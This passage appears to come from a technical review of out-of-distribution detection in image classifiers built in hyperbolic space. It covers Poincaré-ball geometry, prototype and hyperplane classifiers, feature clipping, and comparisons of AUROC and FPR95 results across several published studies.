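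When all classes pulled on an embedding at once, the best path length tested raised AUROC by less than one point on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, even the best path length lowered AUROC by 1.63 points on near-OOD data and 3.07 points on far-OOD data. One possible reason is that other classes pull an embedding away from the class that determines its score. Wang and Xiao therefore tried a second rule, under which only the currently strongest class pulls. This rule gained 1.14 points on held-out ImageNet images, but when transferred unchanged it lost 1.43 points on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 on the ImageNet subset, with a loss in all nine runs. None of the 20,205 embeddings they tracked switched to a different class along the path, so confusion between classes cannot explain the losses.

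They prove that small changes in scores affect the ranking only through pairs of ID and OOD examples with almost equal scores, since no other pairs can swap places. In a separate test, the average relative change among the closest 5% of pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs had the opposite sign to the change in AUROC on all three datasets to which they transferred the method. An improvement in the typical gap between ID and OOD scores is therefore poor evidence of better ranking.

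The experiments are limited to convolutional networks, and several of the AUROC changes are a few hundredths of a point. They also apply the attraction after training, whereas CIDER and its successors pull embeddings together during training. But the accounting of corrected and spoiled pairs holds for any two scores on the same images, including scores from two different networks. In the CIFAR-10 column, the drop from 76.30% for MSP to 67.71% for PID means that PID spoils more pairs than it corrects, by 8.6% of all pairs.

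## Hyperbolic space and the classifiers built in it

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature. Distances in it are unbounded, unlike on the unit sphere, and a ball of large radius has far more volume than a ball of the same radius in flat space. Hyperbolic classifiers measure distances either to curved hyperplanes or to class prototypes.

### Negative curvature and trees

In a tree where every node has two children, depth $n$ holds $2^n$ nodes. If we draw this tree on flat paper with the root in the middle and each level one unit farther out, the 1,024 nodes at depth 10 lie on a circle with a circumference of about 63, which leaves 0.06 units for each. Each further level is more crowded, because the number of nodes grows exponentially while the circumference grows only in proportion to the radius.

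In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference $2\pi\sinh r$, which grows like $e^r$ when r is large. At radius 10 the circumference is about 69,000, or 68 units per node. The circle's area grows at the same rate, and in n dimensions the volume of a ball grows roughly as $e^{(n-1)r}$. A tree that would be too crowded to draw in a flat plane therefore fits easily in hyperbolic space.

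Shortest paths also behave as they do in a tree. The path from one leaf of a tree to another climbs to their common ancestor and comes down again. In hyperbolic space, the shortest path between two points far from the centre bends inwards in much the same way. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2022) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous analogue of a tree. It cites earlier proofs that hyperbolic space can hold a tree with arbitrarily low distortion in any number of dimensions, whereas flat space needs many dimensions to hold one accurately.

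Image classes often form a tree. For example, wolves and foxes are carnivores, and carnivores and rodents are mammals. This is the usual argument for building a classifier in hyperbolic space, though some hyperbolic classifiers don't use a class hierarchy.

### The Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball represents hyperbolic space as the inside of an ordinary ball, with radius 1 if the curvature is −1. (For curvature −c the radius is $1/\sqrt{c}$.) The hyperbolic distance between two points x and y in the ball is

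$$d(x,y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator goes to zero as either point approaches the edge, so equal steps on the page cover more and more hyperbolic distance. The edge itself is infinitely far away. Setting one point to the centre gives the hyperbolic radius of an embedding e:

$$r = 2\operatorname{artanh}\lVert e\rVert = \ln\frac{1+\lVert e\rVert}{1-\lVert e\rVert}$$

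The table shows the radius at several Euclidean norms. For two points with the same norm in perpendicular directions, it also shows the distance between them and the length of the path between them through the centre.

| Euclidean norm | Hyperbolic radius r | Distance at right angles | Detour through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.89 |
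| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 10.59 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 14.51 | 15.20 |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 on the page adds 2.35 to the hyperbolic radius, while an equal step from the centre to 0.09 adds only 0.18. Near the centre, the direct route is 0.71 times as long as the detour, as in flat space. Near the edge, the direct route is shorter by a constant 0.69. This difference becomes a smaller fraction of the route's length as distances grow, so the geometry becomes more tree-like.

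Most hyperbolic image classifiers are hybrids. An ordinary network computes a feature vector v, which can have any length, and the exponential map then carries it into the ball:

$$e = \tanh(\lVert v\rVert)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The map keeps the direction of v and shrinks its length to below 1. Substituting the mapped vector into the formula for the hyperbolic radius gives $r = 2\lVert v\rVert$, twice the length of the feature vector.

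Ordinary features would land far from the origin. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained by Cetin and colleagues, the average feature length was 5.8 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on CIFAR-100, which would correspond to radii of 11.7 and 22.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of anything above about 9 rounds to exactly 1 (own arithmetic). This puts the point on the edge of the ball, where the distance formula breaks down, so implementations need some safeguard.

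### The hyperplane classifier

In an ordinary linear layer, a class's logit equals the length of its weight vector times the signed distance from the features to a hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. *Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) extends this formulation to hyperbolic space.

Each class k has a point $q_k$ in the ball and a normal vector $a_k$. Its hyperplane consists of all the shortest paths that leave $q_k$ at right angles to $a_k$. In the ball, it appears as a curved surface that meets the edge at right angles, or a flat one if it passes through the centre.

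To compute the distance, first shift the whole space so that $q_k$ moves to the centre. Möbius addition, the hyperbolic counterpart of adding vectors, does this:

$$x\oplus y = \frac{(1+2\langle x,y\rangle+\lVert y\rVert^2)\,x+(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)\,y}{1+2\langle x,y\rangle+\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

With $u_k = (-q_k)\oplus e$ as the shifted embedding, the logit is

$$z_k = \frac{2\lVert a_k\rVert}{1-\lVert q_k\rVert^2}\;\operatorname{arsinh}\left(\frac{2\,\langle u_k,a_k\rangle}{(1-\lVert u_k\rVert^2)\,\lVert a_k\rVert}\right)$$

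The arsinh term is the signed distance to the hyperplane, and the factor in front is the length of the normal vector, measured in the hyperbolic metric at $q_k$.

The formula is much simpler when the hyperplane passes through the centre. If θ is the angle between the embedding and the normal vector, the signed distance d satisfies $\sinh d = \sinh r\cos\theta$. An embedding that points along the normal is at distance r from the hyperplane, and its logit is $2\lVert a_k\rVert r$, which grows without limit as the embedding moves outwards.

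### The prototype classifier

A hyperbolic prototype classifier represents each class by a point $\mu_k$ and uses the negative distance as the logit:

$$z_k = -\gamma\, d(e,\mu_k)$$

Here γ is the scale factor. The distance is usually not squared, unlike in the Euclidean classifier described earlier, and this limits the gap between two logits. By the triangle inequality, the distances from an embedding to two prototypes differ by at most the distance between the prototypes, so the gap is at most $\gamma\,d(\mu_j,\mu_k)$.

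Suppose two prototypes lie on opposite sides of the centre, each at radius 2. An embedding at the first prototype has distances of 0 and 4 to the two prototypes. If it moves outwards along the same line to radius 10, the distances become 8 and 12, and the gap is still 4. In the Euclidean example with prototypes at 0 and 4, the gap between squared distances grew from 16 to 96 as the embedding moved from 0 to −10, but the gap between unsquared distances would have stayed at 4. The gap therefore stays at 4 because the logits use unsquared distances, not because the space is curved.

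Li, Kuno and colleagues (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data*, work out what happens far from the centre in general. For an embedding at a large radius r in the direction ξ (a vector of length 1), they show that

$$d(e,\mu_k) = r + b_\xi(\mu_k) + O(e^{-2r}), \qquad b_\xi(\mu_k)=\ln\frac{\lVert\xi-\mu_k\rVert^2}{1-\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

The function b, known as the Busemann function, depends on the direction of the embedding but not on its radius. The formula here is converted to the ball from the coordinate system that Li and colleagues use. Because r is the same for every class, it cancels in the softmax, so far from the centre the class probabilities depend almost entirely on direction. The common term $-\lVert e\rVert^2$ cancels in the Euclidean classifier in the same way.

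### Where the prototypes come from

The simplest options are to learn the prototypes along with the network or to compute each one as a hyperbolic average of its class's embeddings.

A second option is to put the prototypes on the edge of the ball, where they are called ideal prototypes. Every embedding is infinitely far from them, so the classifier replaces the distance with the Busemann function $b_{\mu_k}(e) = \ln\left(\lVert\mu_k-e\rVert^2/(1-\lVert e\rVert^2)\right)$. This function is 0 for every class when the embedding is at the centre, and $-r$ when the embedding lies in the direction of the prototype at hyperbolic distance $r$ from the centre. The logit is $-b_{\mu_k}(e)$, so the logit of the true class can grow without limit, as it can with hyperplanes.

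The third option is to derive the positions from a class hierarchy. Grossmann and Flo, in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, tested whether curvature helps with this. They fitted prototypes for 27 painting styles to features from CLIP, a pre-trained vision model they left unchanged, and added a penalty that pulled the prototypes' layout towards a given tree. Across 150 fits, hyperbolic prototypes kept related styles together better than Euclidean ones. Recall of sibling styles among the five nearest neighbours was 8.7 percentage points higher, and recall of cousins was 15.2 points higher. The results for how well the layouts reproduced the whole tree depended on the choice of reference tree, and the paper claims no winner there. These findings support the usual argument from trees for local structure on one dataset, but not for the hierarchy as a whole.

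### Balanced Hyperbolic Learning

In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) place their classifier's prototypes using only the hierarchy, before the network has seen any images.

1. Write the hierarchy as a graph with the classes as leaves, and count the edges on the shortest path between every pair of nodes. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 superclasses of five classes each. Two classes in the same superclass are 2 edges apart, and two classes in different superclasses are 4 apart.
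2. Give every node, including superclasses and the root, a point in a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball. Poincaré embeddings, an older method for placing hierarchies in hyperbolic space, supply the starting positions.
3. Move the points for 10,000 epochs to minimise a distortion loss and a norm-balancing loss.
4. Keep the points of the classes as prototypes, and fix them.
5. Train the network with cross-entropy on the logits $-\gamma\,d(e,\mu_k)$, with γ = 10, so that each image's embedding moves towards the prototype of its class.

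The distortion loss compares the hyperbolic distance between two points with the number of edges $D_{ij}$ between their nodes:

$$L_d = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\lvert d(\mu_i,\mu_j)-D_{ij}\rvert}{D_{ij}}$$

The absolute value is missing from the printed equation, but the loss makes no sense without it, since it would be lowest with all the points in the same place. The norm-balancing loss keeps nodes on the same level of the hierarchy at the same radius:

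$$L_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell\sum_{i\in\ell}(r_i-m_\ell)^2$$

Here n is the number of nodes, $r_i$ is the hyperbolic radius of node i, and $m_\ell$ is the average radius on level ℓ. The total loss in epoch t of E is $L_d + (t/E)\,\tau L_n$, so the weight on the balancing term $L_n$ rises from near zero to τ during training. The constant τ is 0.01 for hierarchies with two levels and 0.1 for deeper ones.

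Balancing matters when some branches of the hierarchy are much smaller than others. Kasarla and colleagues argue that existing methods push small branches towards the centre, which they want to keep free for general or uncertain inputs. If a class had its prototype there, an unfamiliar image near the centre would look like a member of that class.

The two losses put the prototypes at a moderate radius. On CIFAR-100, 4,750 of the 4,950 pairs of classes belong to different superclasses and should be 4 apart. If their directions are roughly at right angles, that requires a radius of about 2.3, or a Euclidean norm of 0.82 (own arithmetic). Each class is also 2 edges from the root, which requires a radius of 2 if the root is at the centre. No layout satisfies both requirements, and the more numerous pairs have more weight in the loss. This estimate puts the classes much closer to the centre than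 ordinary ResNet-18 features for CIFAR-100, which would land at a radius of 22.6, although Kasarla and colleagues describe the classes as lying near the edge.

They compared their layout with two older ones on CIFAR-100:

| Source of the prototypes | Distortion | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embeddings | 0.714 | 61.2 |
| Hyperbolic entailment cones | 0.172 | 52.1 |
| Balanced hyperbolic embeddings | 0.026 | 73.4 |

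The balanced layout reproduces the hierarchy best and classifies most accurately. Low distortion doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, since entailment cones distort the hierarchy much less than Poincaré embeddings do but classify less accurately.

### Why embeddings drift to the edge

With a hyperplane classifier, once an embedding is on the correct side of its class's hyperplane, moving it outwards usually lowers the loss further, because the logit of the true class keeps growing. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021, not the team behind temperature scaling) shows this in a small network for handwritten digits with a two-dimensional ball. The embeddings started near the centre and moved to the edge during training. By the end the gradient had vanished, even though the loss was rising slightly.

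Guo and colleagues attribute the stall to the geometry. In hyperbolic space, the gradient with respect to an embedding is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-\lVert e\rVert^2)^2}{4}$$

This factor is 0.25 at the centre, 0.009 at a norm of 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. An embedding near the edge therefore hardly moves, even if it is on the wrong side of the hyperplane and has a high loss. The layers before the exponential map learn from the same gradient, so they stop improving as well.

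The explanation depends on how the network passes gradients back. Guo and colleagues apply the factor above before the derivative of the exponential map. Under the plain chain rule this factor does not appear, and since $r = 2\lVert v\rVert$, the radius changes with the length of the features at the same rate everywhere in the ball (own derivation). Cetin and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents with a hyperbolic last layer, had exploding gradients instead. Unstable training seems to be common in these hybrids, but the gradients don't always vanish.

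Prototypes inside the ball give embeddings a reason to stop. Each logit gap is as large as the triangle inequality allows when the embedding sits exactly on its own prototype, so the loss is lowest there. Getting there can take very long, however. Li and colleagues analyse embeddings that follow the gradient of the loss freely while the prototypes stay fixed. Far from the centre, the radius changes at a rate of

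$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx 2\beta\,e^{-2r}$$

where β depends on the direction of the embedding and on its class. While β is positive and roughly constant, the embedding moves outwards, and each further unit of radius takes about 7.4 times as long as the previous one. An embedding that starts far out in a poor direction can drift outwards at first. As it turns towards a better direction, β becomes negative and the embedding drifts back, just as slowly. A training run may well end before it has returned.

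Li and colleagues prove that, with ideal prototypes, the embeddings move out toward the edge of the space and do not return. Their analysis updates each embedding directly. In a real network, the embeddings of different images change together because they depend on the same weights, so the exact rates may not carry over to real training.

### Clipping the features

Guo and colleagues keep embeddings away from the edge by shortening any feature vector that is longer than a cap R before it enters the exponential map:

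$$\operatorname{clip}(v) = \min\left(1,\frac{R}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)v$$

No embedding can then have a hyperbolic radius above 2R. The paper uses R = 1, which limits the radius to 2 and the Euclidean norm to 0.76. At that norm, the gradient factor is about 18% of its value at the centre. The unclipped baseline also has a cap, R = 15, but it is only there to prevent numerical errors and allows radii up to 30.

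Clipping recovered most of the accuracy that hyperbolic classifiers had lost relative to Euclidean ones (all figures in per cent):

| Dataset | Euclidean | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.12 | 94.42 | 99.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81 | 88.82 | 94.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.24 | 72.26 | 75.88 |
| ImageNet | 69.82 | 65.74 | 68.45 |

The cap can also be too tight. Accuracy fell when R was very small, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, presumably because the classes no longer had enough room.

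Guo and colleagues also tried two milder alternatives to clipping. Penalizing the norm of the embeddings raised accuracy to 92.71% on CIFAR-10 and 73.34% on CIFAR-100, less than clipping did. Training with a temperature below 1 makes the logits larger, so embeddings don't have to move as far to reach a low loss. With a carefully chosen temperature, this method came close to clipping in two dimensions but was much worse in 64.

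### Is a clipped classifier still hyperbolic?

Cetin and colleagues argue that clipping removes the instability but also loses what makes the space hyperbolic. In an appendix to their work on game-playing agents, they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with and without clipping and measured the lengths of the test images' feature vectors just before the exponential map. They also compared clipping with their method, S-RYM, which applies spectral normalisation, as SNGP does, and divides the features by the square root of their dimension. The lengths below are means and standard deviations over the test images.

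| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 feature length | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 feature length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 94.92 | 5.85 ± 0.75 | 76.86 | 11.30 ± 1.57 |
| Hyperbolic, clipped | 94.81 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 76.75 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hyperbolic, S-RYM | 95.12 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 77.49 | 0.85 ± 0.08 |

In the clipped classifiers, the feature vectors of practically all images reached the cap. Once a feature vector is longer than the cap, its length no longer affects the output, so the network learns only its direction. These embeddings all lie on a sphere inside the ball, and the sphere has one dimension fewer than the ball. Cetin and colleagues argue that such a space roughly resembles a Euclidean space of that lower dimension with a rescaled metric, which could explain why clipped and Euclidean classifiers perform similarly.

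The distance formula supports them. Between two points at the same radius r whose directions differ by an angle θ, the distance satisfies

$$\cosh d = \cosh^2 r - \sinh^2 r\,\cos\theta$$

With r fixed, the distance depends only on the angle, as it does for the spherical embeddings of CIDER and its successors. Distances are also bounded again, and with R = 1 no two embeddings can be more than 4 apart.

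Guo and colleagues had already defended clipping by showing that the region inside the cap is still strongly curved. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees in hyperbolic space, and for three points within the cap the shortfall was 58 degrees. They also placed the nouns of WordNet, a large lexical hierarchy, in ten dimensions. The mean average precision, which measures how well the layout reproduces the hierarchy, was 0.860 in hyperbolic space with clipping, 0.851 in hyperbolic space without it, and 0.059 in Euclidean space.

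Both arguments can be right. The region inside the cap is hyperbolic, but the clipped image classifiers hardly use its interior. The corners of the triangle have radii of about 1.9, 1.6 and 0.3 (own arithmetic), and the trained classifiers lacked this kind of variation. In the WordNet experiment, the points moved freely instead of coming from an image network that overshoots the cap. The objection therefore applies to the classifiers that Cetin and colleagues measured, but not to clipped hyperbolic space itself.

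S-RYM leaves some variation in the radius, and this variation is related to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 97.17% for the 5% of test images with the longest features and 79.64% for the 5% with the shortest. But the spread is modest, at 8 to 9% of the average length, compared with 13 to 14% in the Euclidean classifiers. The gains in accuracy are below one percentage point.

Cetin and colleagues measured only ID images. An OOD image that activates the network weakly could produce a feature vector shorter than the cap, so its embedding would lie inside the sphere. The radius could therefore still help to detect OOD inputs in a clipped classifier, even if it is nearly constant on ID images.

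## How well hyperbolic classifiers separate unfamiliar inputs

In published experiments, hyperbolic classifiers often detect OOD images better than ordinary ones, though the size of the advantage depends on the dataset and the OOD score, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the curvature. Much of the interest in these classifiers comes from the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs land near the centre of the ball or in the gaps between class clusters. If so, both the hyperbolic radius and the distance to the nearest prototype should reveal them. The experiments partly support this, since OOD images tend to land nearer the centre, but the radius alone is a poor detector.

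### The centre-of-the-ball hypothesis

If all the prototypes in a prototype classifier are the same distance from the centre, an embedding at the centre is equally far from each of them, so each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K. On CIFAR-100, that gives a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.01. Midway between two neighbouring prototypes, those two classes share nearly all the probability, so the MSP is about 0.5. Kasarla and colleagues expect OOD images unrelated to the training classes to land near the centre, and slightly related ones to land between clusters.

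Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the radius are different detectors. In an idealised CIFAR-100 layout, every prototype is at radius 2.3, classes are 2 apart within a superclass and about 4 apart otherwise, and the scale factor γ is 10. An embedding halfway from the centre to a prototype then has an MSP of 0.95, by this report's own calculation. An OOD image with half the usual radius can therefore still get a confident label if it lies in the direction of a class.

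The hypothesis also depends less on curvature than it seems to. In a hybrid classifier, the radius is twice the length of the ordinary feature vector, so ranking images by radius is the same as ranking them by feature length, which is possible with any Euclidean network. Hyperbolic training can only change how much the lengths differ between ID and OOD images. Images that activate the network weakly, like the single-coloured ones that the Mahalanobis score fails to detect, should be near the centre, but the geometry doesn't force OOD images to activate the network weakly.

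The idea that distance from the centre measures a classifier's confidence goes back to *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019). The test used a hyperbolic network with about 99% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The OOD images were handwritten characters from Omniglot, resized to 28 by 28 pixels and matched to MNIST's background colour. Most of the characters landed closer to the centre than the digits. Distance from the centre distinguished the two datasets better than ordinary Euclidean classifiers did in three cases out of four, over the same range of embedding dimensions.

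This is modest evidence, since it comes from a single pair of datasets, both of handwriting. It also tests only part of the hypothesis, because comparing MNIST with Omniglot can't show whether the radius separates right from wrong answers on MNIST itself, as a measure of confidence should.

Kasarla and colleagues found the same tendency with photographs. In their classifier, most OOD images had a smaller radius than the CIFAR-100 images. In a version with two-dimensional embeddings, the OOD images concentrated towards the centre. However, they show this only in plots, and the radius is not among the 13 OOD scores they evaluate.

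### Radius as an OOD score

Gonzalez-Jimenez, Lionetti and colleagues (2024) measured detection by radius in *Hyperbolic Metric Learning for Visual Outlier Detection*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a hyperbolic last layer, some with ordinary cross-entropy and some with a supervised contrastive loss. The table gives averages over three OOD datasets of scene photographs: LSUN, a resized version of LSUN, and iSUN.

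| Training | OOD score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Radius | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 32.4 | 95.2 |
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 26.5 | 95.6 |
| Contrastive | Radius | 46.1 | 90.5 |
| Contrastive | Energy | 50.6 | 90.2 |
| Contrastive | MSP | 32.3 | 93.4 |
| Contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 8.2 | 98.6 |

An AUROC of 82.9% is far above chance, so OOD images did lie nearer the centre on average. But the radius was by far the worst of the three scores under cross-entropy training, and it still trailed MSP and the nearest-neighbour score after contrastive training. Its FPR95 in the contrastive network also varied widely, at 10.3% on LSUN and 62.0% on the resized version of the same collection.

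The nearest-neighbour score had an advantage in this comparison because Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues chose the number of neighbours on the same three datasets. That doesn't explain why the radius did poorly against MSP, which has no such setting. The result makes sense if many OOD images land at an ordinary radius but away from the training images. A nearest-neighbour score can detect such images, but the radius can't because it doesn't depend on direction.

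The same paper also tested the hypothesis by training on synthetic outliers. The method picks the training embeddings with the smallest norms, samples new points around them, and trains the network to push the sampled points towards the centre while keeping real training images near the edge. If unfamiliar images belong near the centre, this training should help the network detect them.

Adding synthetic outliers made little difference. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over four far-OOD datasets was 28.5% without them and 29.0% with them. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 went from 15.8% to 15.6%, but AUROC fell from 97.8% to 95.8% (recalculated from the individual datasets, since the printed average of 95.3% does not match them). Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that hyperbolic space may already separate the classes well enough, or that their sampling distribution may be too limited. A third possibility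 is that real OOD images do not resemble points sampled on the inner side of the training data.

### Balanced Hyperbolic Learning on CIFAR-100

Kasarla and colleagues provide the broadest comparison between a hyperbolic classifier and an ordinary one. Their method fixes the class prototypes in advance according to a class hierarchy. The figures here come from the preprint of their paper, which has since appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* (2026).

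The experiments used a 34-layer ResNet, trained for 200 epochs with each kind of classifier under the same procedure, and results were averaged over three runs. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the far-OOD datasets were MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, and the near-OOD datasets were CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

Most of the 13 scores are variations on a few ideas. GEN measures how spread out the class probabilities are. DICE, ASH and SCALE prune or rescale parts of the network before computing a score, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features. Gram and SHE compare features with patterns stored from training, and NNGuide combines energy with nearest neighbours. In the table, E is the Euclidean network, H is the hyperbolic one, and all figures are percentages.

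| Score | Far FPR95, E | Far FPR95, H | Far AUROC, E | Far AUROC, H | Near AUROC, E | Near AUROC, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.24 | 49.46 | 77.05 | 82.43 | 77.48 | 78.01 |
| MSP, temperature-scaled | 57.54 | 48.61 | 78.18 | 83.02 | 78.29 | 78.25 |
| ODIN | 60.96 | 49.45 | 76.63 | 82.96 | 78.06 | 77.94 |
| Gram | 83.33 | 57.78 | 62.31 | 76.84 | 46.60 | 62.37 |
| Energy | 58.47 | 55.41 | 77.65 | 81.74 | 78.18 | 77.45 |
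| Nearest neighbour | 47.95 | 44.00 | 83.29 | 85.50 | 78.45 | 78.84 |
| DICE | 64.61 | 54.67 | 74.35 | 80.96 | 74.29 | 77.64 |
| RankFeat | 73.03 | 49.91 | 68.98 | 81.25 | 60.59 | 64.87 |
| ASH | 67.48 | 55.29 | 76.88 | 76.83 | 75.20 | 75.44 |
| SHE | 77.07 | 53.78 | 67.09 | 82.02 | 68.76 | 78.77 |
| GEN | 54.66 | 48.70 | 79.21 | 82.96 | 79.08 | 78.18 |
| NNGuide | 65.44 | 57.93 | 76.37 | 81.23 | 75.27 | 77.47 |
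| SCALE | 57.65 | 53.31 | 79.68 | 79.20 | 77.66 | 77.18 |

On far-OOD data, the hyperbolic network improves FPR95 for all 13 scores and AUROC for 11 of them. With MSP, FPR95 improves by almost 9 points and AUROC by more than 5. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs, where FPR95 had a standard deviation of about 1 point for the Euclidean network and 0.2 points for the hyperbolic one.

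The improvement varies widely between datasets. With MSP, FPR95 falls from 46.0% to 27.7% on SVHN, from 64.7% to 56.9% on MNIST, and from 61.3% to 53.7% on Textures, but only from 61.0% to 59.6% on Places365. SVHN accounts for about half of the total improvement (own arithmetic).

The largest gains also occur with scores that work badly on the Euclidean network, such as Gram and SHE. Someone choosing a detector would compare the best score on each network. For far-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score is best on both, and the hyperbolic network leads by 2.2 points of AUROC, compared with 5.4 points with MSP.

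Near-OOD detection barely changes. AUROC rises by half a point for MSP and falls for five scores, including energy. The Euclidean network has the best near-OOD result in the table, 79.08%. The spherical prototype methods have the same weakness on CIFAR-10.

Near-OOD results were more favourable to the hyperbolic network in another experiment, in which Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other half as OOD. Averaged over five splits, the hyperbolic network had an AUROC of 82.55%, compared with 77.83% for the Euclidean one. The task is hard because the OOD images come from the same collection as the training images, and many belong to a superclass that the network has partly seen. The hierarchy may help more when the unseen classes fit into it.

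The hyperbolic network also tended to assign these OOD images to a training class closer to their true place in the hierarchy. The Euclidean baseline was not given the hierarchy, so this result shows the value of giving a network that information but does not show whether curvature helped.

### Balanced Hyperbolic Learning on ImageNet-100

Kasarla and colleagues repeated the comparison with ImageNet-100 as ID, using a hierarchy of six levels. The far-OOD datasets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the near-OOD datasets were NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet classes outside the training set that resemble the training classes. Five of the 12 scores show the range of results (in per cent):

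| Score | Far FPR95, E | Far FPR95, H | Far AUROC, E | Far AUROC, H | Near AUROC, E | Near AUROC, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.08 | 47.98 | 90.06 | 91.46 | 84.56 | 86.00 |
| Energy | 45.23 | 39.38 | 92.03 | 93.49 | 82.58 | 87.18 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.13 | 45.74 | 93.58 | 92.99 | 81.11 | 87.86 |
| GEN | 37.10 | 37.25 | 89.92 | 89.96 | 81.04 | 80.24 |
| SCALE | 26.31 | 25.69 | 88.14 | 86.21 | 80.81 | 79.83 |

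The pattern is nearly the reverse of that on CIFAR-100. For far-OOD data, the best AUROC is about the same on the Euclidean network (93.58%) and the hyperbolic one (93.49%). The nearest-neighbour score, the best choice on CIFAR-100, is clearly worse on the hyperbolic network, where its FPR95 rises from 37.13% to 45.74%. For near-OOD data, the best AUROC rises from 84.56% on the Euclidean network to 87.86% on the hyperbolic one.

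The hyperbolic network still improves FPR95 and far-OOD AUROC for 10 of the 12 scores, so the paper's claim that hyperbolic embeddings help detection holds for most scores. But which kind of OOD input benefits depends on the dataset. The deeper ImageNet hierarchy could explain the better near-OOD results, though the ID and OOD images also differ between the two datasets.

### Clipped classifiers

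Clipped hyperbolic classifiers use hyperplanes instead of prototypes and cap the length of the features. The two studies that tested them against Euclidean networks reached opposite conclusions.

Guo and colleagues, who introduced clipping, reported in 2021 that clipped hyperbolic networks detected OOD inputs better than Euclidean ones. They trained WideResNets and tested them on six OOD datasets, using MSP as the score. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 fell from 49.56% to 43.74% and AUROC rose from 89.53% to 91.38%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 73.05% to 63.50%, but AUROC rose only from 82.74% to 83.43%.

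They describe the clipped classifiers as consistently better, but the averages depend heavily on SVHN and Textures. Over the other four datasets, clipping makes average AUROC slightly worse for the CIFAR-10 network (91.8% against 91.9%) and clearly worse for the CIFAR-100 network (82.0% against 83.7%, own arithmetic). The largest drop is on a cropped version of LSUN, where AUROC for the CIFAR-100 network falls from 93.09% to 87.21%.

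Kasarla and colleagues re-implemented the clipped classifier for CIFAR-100 and obtained an average AUROC of 73.38% with MSP, below their Euclidean baseline (77.05%). They also tested a published Poincaré ResNet, whose inner layers are also hyperbolic, and it reached only 58.27%.

Three of the OOD datasets appear in both papers, so we can check where the disagreement comes from. All values are percentages for MSP with CIFAR-100 as ID.

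| Classifier | Measure | Textures | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, Guo and colleagues | AUROC | 77.52 | 84.32 | 76.90 |
| Euclidean, Kasarla and colleagues | AUROC | 76.60 | 84.79 | 76.91 |
| Clipped, Guo and colleagues | AUROC | 83.26 | 89.53 | 76.94 |
| Euclidean, Guo and colleagues | FPR95 | 83.67 | 84.56 | 81.01 |
| Euclidean, Kasarla and colleagues | FPR95 | 61.25 | 46.00 | 60.99 |
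| Clipped, Guo and colleagues | FPR95 | 64.91 | 53.11 | 79.66 |

The papers' AUROCs for the Euclidean baseline are within a point of each other, so the gap in AUROC is specific to the clipped classifier. The re-implementation was also tested on MNIST, but the extra dataset can't explain the gap. If the re-implementation had matched the original on the three shared datasets, its AUROC on MNIST would have had to be about 44%, worse than guessing, to produce the gap (own arithmetic).

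The networks differ in architecture and training length, and either difference could affect the results. Kasarla and colleagues don't give the accuracy of their re-implementation alongside its detection results, so readers can't tell whether it trained as well as the original, which reached 75.88%. Their low figure is a reason to doubt that clipping reliably improves detection, but it doesn't refute the original result.

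The FPR95 values differ greatly between the papers even for the Euclidean networks, whose AUROCs are nearly identical, probably because the papers define FPR95 differently. Kasarla and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark, whose software appears to treat OOD as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it detects 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of the usual definition. FPR95 values can still be compared within each paper, but comparing them between these papers is risky.

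### A hyperbolic network without a class hierarchy

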